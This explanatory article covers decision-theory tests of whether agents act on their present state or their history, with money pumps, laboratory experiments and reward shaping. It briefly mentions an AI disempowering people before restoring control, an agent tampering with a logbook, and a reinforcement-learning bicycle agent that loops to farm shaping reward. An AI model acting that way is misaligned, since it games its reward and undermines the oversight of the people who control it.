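# Path-reversal and costly-cycle tests: does an agent act on its present state or on how it got there?

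## What separates a state-based agent from a history-dependent one?

Path-reversal and costly-cycle tests are used to find out whether the choices of an agent, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, depend only on the present state of the world or also on the past. In a path-reversal test, the experimenter leads the agent away from a situation and back by the same steps, then compares its choices before and after. This is a kind of route test, in which the experimenter brings an agent to one situation by different routes and compares what it does next. In a costly-cycle test, the experimenter offers the agent a series of trades, each with a small fee, that would leave it with what it first held and less money. If the agent accepts them all, the series is a money pump.

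Both designs assume that the experimenter can say when two situations count as the same. A small game helps to show what that involves.

### The swap game

An agent holds one of three items, A, B or C, and some coins. At each step it can keep its item for free or swap it for either of the others for a fee of one coin. Suppose it starts with A, ten coins and four steps left.

The *state* is the experimenter's description of everything about the world that should matter at a given moment. Here it consists of the item, the coins and the number of steps left, so the opening state is (A, 10, 4). It includes coins and steps because they limit what the agent can still do. If the experimenter varies the fee or offers only one swap at a time, the state should also include the current offer. The *history* is the sequence of states and actions that led to the present state, and a *trajectory* is the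 whole sequence from start to end. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, including those that never come up.

Now take two agents. One swaps A for B and then B for A. The other swaps A for C and then C for A. Each has spent two coins and two steps, so both stand in the state (A, 8, 2) with different histories behind them. A *state-based* agent chooses the same way, or with the same probabilities, after either history. A *history-dependent* agent does not. (An agent that simply kept A for two steps is no use for this comparison: it has ten coins, which puts it in a different state.)

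### Four things the agent might value

The agent's choice at (A, 8, 2) depends on what it values. The table lists four possible agents, where s₀ to s₄ are the successive states and a₀ to a₃ are the actions between them. All four also value the coins they have left at the end.

| What the agent values | Value of a trajectory, apart from coins | Example in the swap game |
|---|---|---|
| The final state | u(s₄) | Ending with B is worth three coins more than ending with A or C |
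| Each state it passes through | r(s₁) + … + r(s₄) | Holding B is worth 0.6 of a coin per step |
| Each move | r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + r(s₃, a₃, s₄) | Every swap is fun, and the fun is worth two coins |
| The whole trajectory | U(s₀, a₀, …, s₄), which does not split into steps | Having held all three items by the end is worth five coins |

The agent that cares about its final item swaps A for B once, since it gains three coins' worth for a fee of one. The agent that enjoys holding B swaps immediately, because two steps of holding B are worth 1.2 coins to it. With only one step left it would keep A, because one step of B is worth only 0.6 coins, less than the fee. The agent that enjoys swapping swaps twice and ends with six coins. Each agent would make the same choices whatever route it took to (A, 8, 2).

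The collector wants to have held all three items. If it reached its present state through B, it still needs C and will pay a coin to get it, but if it came through C, it needs B. Its best choice therefore depends on the path it took, even though its present state is the same.

The reason is that a sum of rewards splits, at any moment, into a part already earned and a part still to come. Nothing the agent does now can change the part already earned, so that part drops out when it compares one action with another. The part still to come depends only on the present state and on what the agent does from here. Write Vₖ(s) for the best total still within reach from state s with k steps left, and s′ for the state to which action a leads. Then

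V₀(s) = u(s)

Vₖ(s) = the maximum, over the actions a open in s, of r(s, a, s′) + Vₖ₋₁(s′)

If r is zero, the agent has a *final-state utility*, meaning it values only the state in which things end. If r depends only on s′, the agent is rewarded for the states it reaches, and the general form also covers rewards for moves. Every value can be calculated by working backwards from the last step, without using the history. The same argument holds when chance is involved, because the agent then averages over the possible next states.

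When rewards add up, some best policy is guaranteed to ignore the past, but an agent may follow another best policy that doesn't. For example, the agent that wants to end with B loses nothing by waiting until the last step to swap, so it has two equally good actions at (A, 8, 2) and could let its history decide between them. The guarantee also requires the agent to maximise the expected sum of its rewards. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total may turn down a gamble when it has earned little and take the same gamble when it has earned a lot, so its choice depends on its past earnings.

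### Future states and everything else

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead separates preferences about future states, meaning the state of the world after a course of action is over and typically long after, from all other preferences, including those about what happens along the way. His example, borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to trade one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. Yudkowsky presents the customer as self-defeating, but Byrnes objects that this assumes the customer cares which pizza they end up with. A customer who has no interest in pizza but loves making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen gets the entertainment they want for a few cents.

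That customer is the agent in the swap game that enjoys swapping. Their preference is not about future states, but their policy is state-based, because they send back any pizza they are given, whatever they have already sent back. The same is true of two people Byrnes mentions in the comments, one who prefers to say what is on their mind and one who prefers to hold the fork in the left hand. A commenter adds Achilles, who joins every battle without hesitation because that is what the bravest warrior does. The commenter calls this a goal about the journey, but Achilles needs no memory of earlier battles to act on it.

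So caring about the journey does not by itself make an agent history-dependent; it depends on the form of the preference. The case that matters most to Byrnes is an AI that people can switch off and that does not resist. He suggests that such an AI should weigh, among other things, whether humans will remain in control. He argues that no ranking of end states captures this, because a plan that disempowers people now and restores their control later still satisfies "humans will ultimately wind up in control". An AI that lost a point for each moment without human control would be adding up a sum, so it would need to know only the present state. An AI for which a single lapse spoiled everything would also need to know whether a lapse had already happened.

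One commenter on the post thinks that even preferences over whole trajectories are too narrow. Whether people can switch the AI off depends on what would happen if they tried, and a trajectory records only what did happen. On this view, the broadest preferences are over policies. The table above is therefore incomplete, because two policies can produce the same trajectory but differ in what they would have done if someone had pressed the switch.

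### What an agent does and why it does it

History dependence is a property of an agent's policy, meaning how the agent behaves. A preference about the past is one possible reason for history-dependent behavior, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose two agents care only about the final item, and C turns out to be broken. The agent that came through C knows this, but the one that came through B doesn't. They may well choose differently at (A, 8, 2), even though neither cares about the past for its own sake, because their routes gave them different information. Decision theorists would say they have different *belief states*, the probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states given what it has observed.

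Conversely, an agent can have a preference about its past that doesn't affect what it does next. The agent that enjoys holding B would rather have come through B than through C, because that route gave it enjoyment worth 0.6 of a coin. But its next choice can't change whether it had that enjoyment.

Byrnes considers agents that search over plans and pick the one that scores best. He defines a preference as whatever does the scoring, which makes it part of the algorithm rather than a summary of behaviour. This definition works well for a program whose code someone can read. With people and animals, an experimenter mostly sees choices and has to infer the reasons for them.

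### Any behaviour is best for something

That argument is harder to make than it looks, because a utility function over whole trajectories can justify any behavior. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which credits the point to Rohin Shah, notes that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Suppose an agent in the swap game goes from A to B to C and back to A, then keeps A. It is three coins poorer and holds what it started with. But if its utility function assigns 1 to that exact trajectory and 0 to every other, the agent has done as well as it could.

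The trick works for any complete policy without randomness, not just a single trajectory. The agent gets one point at each step where it does what the policy prescribes after the history so far, and no points otherwise. In the four-step game, an agent that follows the policy earns four points, and one that departs from it earns fewer. The points are awarded at each step, but each may depend on the entire history, so they are not rewards for moves in the sense of the table.

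Most such utilities are contrived, but some are not. An airline passenger who flies out and home again has paid to end up where they started, yet AI Impacts observes that nobody who does this worries about having been money-pumped. An agent might care in the same way about "whole delicate histories", in which case almost any behaviour could satisfy its preferences.

Every agent maximises some utility over trajectories, so an experiment cannot test whether a particular agent does. A claim about an agent's values is testable only if it rules out some behaviour. For example, an agent that values only its final item and its coins, and prefers more coins to fewer, would not knowingly pay three coins to get back to A. A toy coherence theorem, which derives orderly preferences from the absence of wasteful choices, also needs a restriction of this kind to rule anything out.

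### Putting the past into the state

The distinction can also become empty through the choice of what the state includes. Suppose swaps are free and an agent accepts two swaps, then refuses all others. If it has gone from A to B and back, it is in state (A, 10, 2) and refuses the next swap. If it has kept A for two steps, it is in the same state but accepts, so under this description it is history-dependent. Adding the number of swaps made to the state turns the two situations into (A, 10, 2, 2) and (A, 10, 2, 0), and the same agent is now state-based. With the one-coin fee, the extra entry would be unnecessary, because the coins would already show how many swaps the agent had made.

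Adding a count of swaps to the state does not make the collector state-based, because it behaves differently after two swaps through B than after two through C. The state would need a list of the items held so far. If the state contains the full history, every agent is state-based, because no two routes lead to the same state.

A longer description that stops short of that extreme still makes predictions. If only the item, the coins, the steps left and the number of swaps matter, then agents arriving through B and through C will choose alike, and the collector's choices contradict this. Adding a record to the description is therefore a legitimate hypothesis, though it leaves fewer pairs of routes on which to test it.

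A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that the world is full of records, and imagines a logbook that records every event as it happens. A preference about the whole course of events could then pass for a preference about a future state, namely the book's contents. Byrnes answers with two limiting cases. If the agent can tamper with the book, it will, and it will look like any other agent pursuing an outcome. If the book is perfect and tamper-proof, he finds it more helpful to say that the agent has preferences over histories and that the book is an implementation detail.

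In the swap game, this lets us tell two agents apart. An agent that wants the experimenter's ledger to list all three items will forge an entry if forging is cheaper than swapping. The collector will not, because a forged entry does not make it true that the collector held C. The two behave alike only where forgery is impossible.

If the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, the exact microscopic state of the universe at some time fixes everything that came before it, so ranking such states amounts to ranking histories. Byrnes accepts this but calls it an irrelevant technicality, because the resulting preference over arrangements of atoms would be unfathomably complicated. In practice, an experimenter therefore has to use "state" to mean something much coarser than the exact condition of the world.

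### What makes a state description fair

Another comment on the post notes that how coarsely to define a state depends on the purpose. Someone planning a school day treats a history lesson as a single state and the order of lessons as a trajectory. Someone thinking about what the lesson teaches treats the Iron Age as a state, and the whole day hardly matters. The commenter proposes to speak of "outcomes" instead, which makes it clear that someone has to judge what counts as one. That seems right, but in an experiment, when the judgement is made matters as much as what it is, because an experimenter who may redefine the state after seeing the choices can make any agent look state-based or history-dependent.

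A fair description of the agent's state, settled in advance, should include whatever affects what the agent can still get. In the swap game, that means the item, the coins, the steps left and the current offer. If the experimenter made every fourth swap free, the description should also include the number of swaps made so far. Otherwise, it should omit that number, which only reflects how the agent got there.

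Whether an agent counts as state-based can depend on whether the state includes the time. Byrnes imagines an AI that works to maximise paperclips at 4:30, minimise them at 4:31, maximise them again at 4:32, and so on. This AI is state-based if the time of day is part of the state. An experimenter who left the time out could see it make opposite choices on two visits to what looked like the same state, and might wrongly conclude that its choices depended on the path it took.

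The hardest question is whether the state includes the agent's own memory. A person who has swapped A away and taken it back remembers doing so, and that memory is as much a part of the world as the coins. But if it counted as part of the state, any agent with a good memory would be state-based by definition. Route tests therefore have to leave it out, and "state-based" is short for something like "state-based on item, coins and steps left". The drawback is that a memory of the route can also carry useful information about what lies ahead, as it did for the agent that found C broken.

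## What does it show if an agent reaches the same state by different routes?

Once the experimenter has decided what counts as part of the state, a route test needs at least two ways to bring an agent to the same state. There are four ways to set this up, and each has a weakness.

### Setting up the comparison

In the simplest version, the experimenter sends some agents in the swap game from A to B and back, and others from A to C and back, so that all of them end at (A, 8, 2). The experimenter then offers everyone the same swap and records who accepts. A coin toss should decide which route each agent takes. If agents pick their own routes, the ones that went through B may be the ones that like B, and that preference, rather than the route, may lead them to choose differently later.

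In a path-reversal test, the experimenter asks an agent holding A whether it would swap for B, leads it away from A and back by the same steps, and asks again. Each agent serves as its own control, but the detour uses up money and time. Suppose a game has three steps and an agent values holding B at 0.6 of a coin per step. It accepts the swap at the start, when three steps of B are worth 1.8 coins, but refuses after the detour, because the one remaining step is worth less than the swap fee. The refusal looks history-dependent, but the agent is responding to its present state, which includes the time left. The experimenter therefore has to refund the fees and restore the original number of steps before asking again. Even then, the agent has heard the question twice and may repeat its first answer to be consistent. A second group that answers twice with no detour in between shows how much of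 any change comes from the repetition.

In direct placement, the experimenter starts an agent at (A, 8, 2) and uses its choice as the baseline for agents that travelled there. People placed this way have no history within the experiment, but they still bring experience from outside it. *On the independence of history* found that, in experiments where people divide money, those who had taken part in earlier experiments tended to keep more for themselves. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the groups on average, so they add noise without favouring one route.

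Finally, an agent can take over a state that another agent produced. One agent swaps its way to (A, 8, 2) and leaves, and a newcomer continues with the same item, coins and steps. The newcomer faces any changes the route made to the world, but did not take the route itself. If the two would choose differently from there, the first agent must have a memory, a habit or some other hidden internal state that affects its choice. A familiar example is the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a project because of what they have already put into it. One would expect the effect to weaken when someone else made the earlier investment.

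### What has to match

All four designs assume that the agents have the same prospects when they choose, meaning the same money, time left and open options, including options that only come up later.

Data from outside the laboratory rarely meet this condition. In a 2008 analysis of the television game show *Deal or No Deal?*, Thierry Post and colleagues found that contestants' willingness to take risks varied with their earlier luck. The economists Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer object in *Are Bygones Bygones?* (2010) that this finding does not settle whether the past matters. Lucky and unlucky contestants have different prizes left to play for and receive different offers from the show's banker, so they face different decisions.

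Hytönen, Baltussen and colleagues (2014) fixed this in a laboratory version of the game, reported in *Path dependence in risky choice*. Each round began with three equally likely prizes. The player picked one of three closed briefcases, and the prize inside was removed. Removing the smallest prize counted as a gain, removing the largest counted as a loss, and removing the middle one left the average prize unchanged. The player then chose between a sure sum and a 50-50 gamble between the two remaining prizes. The researchers set the starting prizes so that players faced each of 24 such choices, with identical amounts, after all three routes.

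Players took the gamble 42.8% of the time after a gain, 42.1% after a loss and 34.6% after the neutral outcome. The rates after a gain and after a loss are both statistically significantly higher than the neutral rate, but the data come from only 19 people, who made their choices in a brain scanner. The researchers excluded ten others, five of them for choosing the same option more than 90% of the time. The amounts on offer were the same, so the route evidently made some difference to these players.

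Even "the same money" can be hard to define. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, gave each of 203 people €8 and four rounds in which to stake up to €2 on the roll of a die, with one chance in six of winning seven times the stake. After round three, people in half the sessions settled up, with losers handing over what they had lost and winners collecting their money. In the other half, gains and losses stayed on paper until the end. Among people who had lost all three rounds, those who had settled up cut their next stake by 12 cents and the others raised theirs by 4. The 16-cent difference was not statistically significant, although Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, had found a 38-cent difference with the same design. Among people who had won at least once, the difference was 22 cents and significant.

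Whether this counts as an effect of the route depends on how the state is described. Two people who have lost the same amount, one with the loss settled and the other with it still on paper, have the same net wealth and face the same last bet. If the state includes only net wealth, they are in the same state and their history makes the difference, but if it includes the cash in the envelope, their states differ. The effect disappeared in two further experiments, with 304 participants, in which wins were more likely but smaller.

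The same experiment shows why before-and-after comparisons need care. The people who lost three times and settled up staked 22 cents less in round four than in round one. But by round four they were poorer and had one round left instead of four, so the drop could reflect their present position as easily as their past.

The payment scheme has to match too. Paying for every task makes people richer or poorer as they go along. The usual remedy is to pay for one task drawn at random, as Hytönen and colleagues did with more than a hundred tasks per person. Cubitt and colleagues point out that this makes each choice part of a much larger problem. The experimenter can then predict the scheme's effect only by assuming something about how people treat the rest of the problem, which is what the experiment is supposed to find out. They instead give each person a single paid decision, which avoids this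 difficulty but is expensive.

### Looking back and looking forward

In the *backward-looking* tests described so far, the agent has already reached the state, and the experimenter checks whether its route changes what it does next. In a *forward-looking* test, the experimenter tells the agent before it starts that two routes lead to the same state, charges extra for one of them, and sees whether the agent pays.

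Suppose a walker can reach a door across a lawn or along a path, and will arrive at the same time either way. The walker dislikes crossing the grass and pays a coin to use the path. This is a preference about the trajectory, since paying leaves the walker at the same door at the same time with one coin less. Once at the door, the walker rings the bell whichever way it came, because it only dislikes crossing the grass, and the walk is over. So it passes the backward-looking test, and an experimenter who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that it doesn't care about routes.

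The final state has to be the same in every respect the walker might care about. If feet leave marks on the lawn, the walker may be giving something up to keep the lawn unmarked, and that is a preference about the final state.

An agent can also pass the forward-looking test and fail the backward-looking one. The table shows what four agents in the swap game would do if the experimenter were going to lead them from A through either B or C and back to A, with two steps left to play. The last agent, which is new, gains the equivalent of five coins if it has held B at any point by the end.

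| What the agent wants | Does its choice at (A, 8, 2) depend on the route? | Most it would pay to go through B instead of C |
|---|---|---|
| To end with B | No | Nothing |
| To hold B for as many steps as are worth the fee | No | 0.6 of a coin |
| To have held all three items | Yes | Nothing |
| To have held B at some point | Yes | One coin |

The collector in the third row still needs whichever item it has not held, so its next choice shows which route it took. Before choosing a route, it has no reason to prefer either one, because both leave it one swap short of a full set. The agent in the last row has a reason to pay, because if it went through C, it would have to buy B later for a coin.

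The table also shows that the size of the fee matters. The agent in the second row will refuse the route through B if an experimenter charges a whole coin for it. The refusal shows only that the agent's preference is worth less than the fee, but the experimenter may conclude that the agent has no preference.

### What follows from a difference, and from none

The backward-looking test has a lopsided logic. Write P(a | s, h) for the probability that an agent takes action a in state s after history h. The agent is state-based if

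P(a | s, h) = P(a | s, h′)

for every state s, every action a and every two histories h and h′ that end in s. A route test estimates both sides for a few pairs of histories in a few states. One reliable difference is enough to refute the claim that the agent is state-based on that description. Finding no difference supports the claim only for the histories tried, because some other pair could still produce one.

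If an agent reliably chooses differently after reaching the same state by different routes, something outside the listed state affects its choice, but the test doesn't identify what. The agent might care about the past for its own sake. It might also have learned something on the way, fallen into a habit or grown tired, or the experimenter might have left something relevant off the list. In Hytönen and colleagues' experiment, brain activity associated with emotion rose after gains and losses, while activity associated with deliberation fell. That fits a passing change of mood at least as well as a considered view about the past.

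In decision theory, the principle of *separability* requires a choice to depend only on what can still be reached, not on the past or on options already closed. It therefore forbids an agent from choosing differently just because it reached the same state by another route. In a decision tree, a diagram whose branches are the possible choices and chance events, the part that follows any choice point can be treated as a separate problem. Separability requires the agent to choose the same way in that problem as it does on reaching that point in the full tree.

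Economists rely on this principle whenever they solve a problem by working backwards from its last step, as in the swap game. It is also very demanding because, as Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) spell out in an earlier version of their paper, the agent's choice may not depend on the number of earlier steps, whether those steps were choices or chance events, or the options given up along the way.

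### The bygones experiment

Cubitt and colleagues tested separability with a choice between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14, which people reached in one of three ways. One group faced it immediately (direct placement). A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which would end the game with nothing. A third group first had to pick six squares one after another, with a single losing square among the eight. The second and third groups each had a 25% chance of reaching the choice, since the third group reached it only if the losing square was one of the two left unpicked.

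They designed the routes around two reasons for expecting separability to fail. The economist Mark Machina proposed one in 1989, starting from the *common ratio effect*. Many people prefer £8 for certain to an 80% chance of £14. When both chances are cut to a quarter, many of the same people prefer a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, does not allow both preferences. If the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of £14 is 1, the first preference implies that the utility of £8 is more than 0.8. The second implies that 0.25 times the utility of £8 is less than 0.2, so the utility of £8 is less than 0.8.

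Machina argued that such people will look back over the whole tree when they reach the choice. Someone who had a 25% chance of getting this far will still see the gamble as a 20% chance of £14 and the sure sum as a 25% chance of £8. They will take the gamble, although they would refuse it if they faced the choice with no history. On this view, both risky routes should lead to more gambling than direct placement. A model from the game-show study, in which people are slow to update the sum they judge gains and losses against, also predicts more gambling.

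The other reason comes from psychology and supports the opposite prediction. People in a good mood tend to be more cautious when they have something serious to lose, and surviving a risk may put them in a good mood. Survivors may also feel they should not push their luck. If so, those who survived one pick should gamble less than those who faced no risk, and those who survived six should gamble least.

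A total of 377 people took part, mostly students at the University of Nottingham, and 144 of them reached the choice.

| Route to the choice | People who started | People who reached the choice | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 | 56% |
| One pick, six losing squares | 162 | 50 | 48% |
| Six picks, one losing square | 167 | 46 | 52% |

These shares do not differ significantly (the chi-squared statistic is 0.67, and significance at the 5% level requires more than 5.99). People who had survived a risk gambled slightly less than the others, contrary to Machina's prediction, and people gambled slightly more with six picks than with one, contrary to the idea about mood.

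Cubitt and colleagues considered several other explanations for this result. People's answers to a later questionnaire were highly systematic, which suggests that the even split between the two options did not come from random choice. They also violated expected utility theory; if they had obeyed it, Machina's argument would have predicted no effect. In one hypothetical pair of choices, 54% took the riskier option at the original chances and 88% took it when the chances were a fifth as large. Mood and backward reasoning could also have cancelled out, so the researchers asked everyone to explain their choice. Only 4 of the 144 people who had made a choice mentioned anything in the past, including one who wrote of not being lucky enough "to get it right twice". The other reasons looked similar in all three groups.

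The null result is better evidence against a large effect than a small one. Across both risky routes, 50% of the survivors gambled. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of having survived a risk runs from 23 percentage points less gambling to 11 points more. If survivors had generally reasoned as Machina proposed, their gambling should have risen by about the 35 points seen in the questionnaire, and the data are strong evidence against that. But an increase of 8 points, about what Hytönen and colleagues found after a gain, is within the interval, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. Detecting a ten-point effect reliably would take about 390 choices on each route. Since three-quarters of the people on a risky route never get to choose, that means recruiting about 1,600 people per route.

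The experiment also covered a narrow range of histories. Everyone who reached the choice had been lucky, because bad luck ended the game. Nobody had spent money or made an earlier decision they might regret, so the experiment didn't test the effect of sunk costs. The results may also depend on the stakes, since a later experiment, *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014), found that violations of much the same principle varied with the size of the prizes.

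### Ignoring the past and changing one's plans

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) followed the same people through several choices and tested two principles. *Consequentialism*, as they use the term, means that choices depend only on what is still possible, so it is close to separability and is not the moral theory of the same name. *Dynamic consistency* requires people to carry out the plan they thought best at the start. A route test tests only consequentialism.

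The 157 participants bet on the colour of a card for a prize of €10. In the first bet, the bag held 100 cards, of which 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Choosing between blue and yellow at random would give slightly better odds than betting on red, but many people dislike bets with unknown odds and choose red. This dislike is called *ambiguity aversion*, and a companion bet on pairs of colours helped identify who had it.

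Later, the participants bet on a second bag of 200 numbered cards. The 100 odd cards and the 100 even cards had the same mix of colours, again 33 red and 67 blue or yellow. Each person first named one colour to bet on if the card was odd and another if it was even. Naming blue for odd and yellow for even is a hedge, because it wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards whatever the mix. Naming red for both wins on 66. The experimenters then announced whether the card drawn was odd or even and let everyone choose again.

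Suppose the card is odd. The bet on yellow for even cards is now worthless, and blue on its own has unknown odds. The position is just like the first bet, so an ambiguity-averse person who ignores closed options will switch to red. One who sticks to the plan will stay with blue, although they chose red in the first bet. An ambiguity-averse person who sees the value of the hedge therefore can't both ignore closed options and stick to the plan.

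When dynamic consistency and consequentialism conflicted, people mostly gave up the plan. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse participants who chose the hedge, 17 switched to red after the announcement and 4 stayed with their plan. Among all 51 ambiguity-averse participants, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. In the whole sample, 73% satisfied consequentialism and 66% satisfied dynamic consistency. The 66% is inflated by people who chose red throughout and so never faced the conflict. Without them, it falls to 39%.

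About a quarter of the participants violated consequentialism. This is compatible with Cubitt and colleagues' null result, because they compared the averages of separate groups, where people who switched in opposite directions would have cancelled out. Bleichrodt and colleagues counted individuals, and classed anyone who switched between red and another colour as a violator, whatever the reason. (They didn't class 17 people who switched between blue and yellow as violators, since those people may have been indifferent.) They never repeated the first bet exactly, so we don't know how many people would have switched between two identical bets. Violations were also nearly as common among people who weren't averse to ambiguity (21%) as among those who were (26%), even though the first group had no hedging reason to stick with a plan. At least some of the switching was therefore probably noise.

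The comparison also assumes that people thought their chances were equally good with both bets, as Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge. Otherwise, the two bets would not count as the same state. A different participant filled each bag, and someone who suspected that the second bag held mostly blue cards would have had a good reason to change colour, whatever they thought about the past.

Earlier work also suggests that people break their plans more readily than they let the past influence them. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles of choice over time, using real money, and found that people violated *timing independence*, the principle that they should choose the same way whether they commit themselves before a risk is resolved or decide afterwards. A person can therefore act on their present state and still abandon a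 plan, because they plan in one state and act in another. Bleichrodt and colleagues did not tell participants that they would get a second choice, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have foreseen this and planned differently had they known.

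## What does it show if an agent pays to go round in a circle?

An agent that accepts every trade in a costly-cycle test has paid for something it already had. Many economists and philosophers treat this as a sign of confused preferences, but an agent can also have good reasons to pay.

### The dean's three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates the pump with a corrupt dean in 1955 who has three contracts on his desk. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The new recruit holds A but prefers C, which pays a lot more. She also prefers B to C and A to B, because each is more prestigious for slightly less money. Each time the dean hints that a better contract might be available, she slips him $20. After three bribes she holds A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean is nodding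 towards C.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz calls preferences cyclical if the agent strictly prefers each item in a sequence to the one before it, and also prefers the first item to the last. The recruit's preferences fit this definition.

A money pump can work even if the agent pays only once. In what Gustafsson calls the standard version, the agent makes the first two trades for free and then trades B for "A-minus", which is A with a little less money. He argues that anyone who prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin, so there must be a payment small enough that they still prefer A-minus to B. This answers the suggestion that an agent could protect itself by never paying for what it prefers.

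The recruit treats each offer as if it were the only one. An agent that foresees the later offers, or remembers the earlier ones, may be able to stop in time. Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole series in advance, because it need not be irrational to lose money to someone who knows more than you.

### Why fixed values stop the circle

Suppose an agent in the swap game values A at five coins, B at seven and C at nine, and the fee is one coin. The experimenter offers B for A, then C for B, then A for C.

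| Swap | Change in the item's value | Fee | Net gain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | +2 | 1 | +1 | Accepts |
| B for C | +2 | 1 | +1 | Accepts |
| C for A | −4 | 1 | −5 | Refuses |

The agent stops with C and eight coins, worth 17 in total, compared with 15 at the start. It paid two fees and gained each time.

No other choice of values would take it all the way round. Write v(x) for the value of item x in coins and c for the fee. The agent accepts a swap only if the gain in value exceeds the fee, so an agent that accepted all three swaps would satisfy

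v(B) − v(A) > c

v(C) − v(B) > c

v(A) − v(C) > c

The three differences on the left add up to zero, because each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The three fees add up to 3c, so paying for all three moves would require 0 > 3c, which is impossible if the fee is positive. The same cancellation works for a circle of any length.

The experimenter has to charge a fee because, without one, an agent that values all three items equally can go round for ever without losing anything.

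The proof assumes that an item is worth the same number of coins however many coins the agent has left, which may not be true of someone who is running out of money. A more general version avoids this assumption. Let u(item, coins) be a final-state utility, and suppose the agent judges each offer by comparing the two positions it could end up in. If it starts with ten coins and accepts all three swaps, then

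u(A, 7) > u(C, 8) > u(B, 9) > u(A, 10)

so it would rather have A with seven coins than A with ten. No agent that prefers more coins to fewer can satisfy this. Planning ahead doesn't help either, since an agent that foresaw the whole trip would compare its two ends directly and stay at home.

A completed circle therefore shows that at least one of three claims is false: that the agent values only where it ends up, that it wants more coins, and that it understands the offers. The test doesn't identify which.

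### Agents with a reason to pay

Suppose an agent doesn't care which item it ends up with but gets a reward worth four coins each time it arrives at B. The experimenter keeps offering swaps in the same order, from A to B to C and back to A. Each lap costs three coins and earns a reward worth four, so the agent gains one coin's worth per lap. It gains nothing by refusing to move, so paying is rational.

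This agent benefits from the swap into B immediately, while the next two swaps only put it in a position to arrive in B again. If the experimenter announces exactly three offers, the agent will accept the first and refuse the other two. It will leave B only if it expects at least three more offers. An experimenter who runs a single lap will therefore see it stop at B, much as an agent that simply likes B would.

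The table compares it with three other agents that might pay to go round the circle. The first has cyclical preferences and judges each offer on its own. The third wants to have made the round trip once, in either direction.

| Why the agent pays | Pays for a second lap? | Pays to go the other way round? | Fee per swap at which it stops circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values each next item two coins more than the last, including A over C | Yes | No | 2 coins |
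| It enjoys every swap, at two coins each | Yes | Yes | 2 coins |
| It gets four coins' worth for each arrival in B | Yes, if enough offers remain | Yes | 1⅓ coins |
| It wants to have made the trip, which is worth five coins | No | Yes | 1⅔ coins |

An experimenter can tell these agents apart by offering a second lap, reversing the order and raising the fee. Few could do so by watching only one completed lap.

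Only the agent that wants to have made the trip is history-dependent. It accepts the first swap if it hasn't yet been round and refuses it if it has. The other three consider only the item they hold, the current offer and, for the agent that likes arriving in B, the offers still to come. Their past makes no difference, even though two of them would pay until their coins ran out.

Conversely, a history-dependent agent may refuse to complete the circle. The collector wants to have held all three items, so it will swap A for B and B for C, then refuse to pay to swap C for A because its set is complete. The agent with values of five, seven and nine gave the same answers, so the costly-cycle test cannot distinguish the two here, although a route test would.

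Any agent that pays to go round in a circle can be defended by saying that it wanted the trip. Gustafsson considers an agent that prefers A-minus to B but prefers B to "A-minus when you could have kept A". If we may divide outcomes this finely, no sequence of choices is ever irrational. He proposes to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Under this rule, returning home after a holiday and never having left would presumably count as different outcomes, since it isn't irrational to want to see Rome, so the air traveller's return ticket is not a money pump. The rule is less useful to an experimenter, who would need to know which preferences are rational before deciding what the agent had done.

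### Rewards that cancel round a loop

Programmers face the same problem when they design rewards for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, learning may be very slow, so programmers often add *shaping rewards* for progress along the way. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm did this with an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the shaping reward repeatedly. This can happen when an agent is rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away.

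Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to rewards that do not come from a *potential*, a number Φ(s) attached to each state. Their safe shaping reward for a move from s to s′, in the notation of Wiewiora (2003), is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate, the factor by which the agent scales down rewards that come one step later. If γ is 1, the reward is just the difference between two potentials. Give A, B and C potentials of 5, 7 and 9, and a lap brings in 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, the same sum that stopped the agent with fixed values.

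With discounting, a loop of n steps from s back to s adds (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s) to the agent's total. This can be nonzero, but the agent would receive the same amount for staying at s for n steps, so the loop still has no advantage.

The reward of four for arriving in B does not have this form, but it would if the agent also lost four each time it left B. That is the same as giving B a potential of 4 and the other items 0. The agent would then accept the swap into B and refuse to leave. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward for moves can change which policy is best.

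Without discounting, the connection between loops and potentials also works in reverse. Suppose the rewards for moves sum to zero round every loop, and the agent can always find a way back. Any two routes from s to s′ then bring in the same total, because each forms a loop with the same way back. The total collected from a fixed starting state to any other state can therefore serve as that state's potential. An agent that maximises the sum of such rewards has no reason to pay to go round in a circle or to take one route rather than another.

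### The fee changes the state

Because the agent pays a fee to go round the circle, it never returns to exactly the state it started in. In the four-step swap game, an agent that starts at (A, 10, 4) and goes round once finishes at (A, 7, 1), with the same item but fewer coins and less time left.

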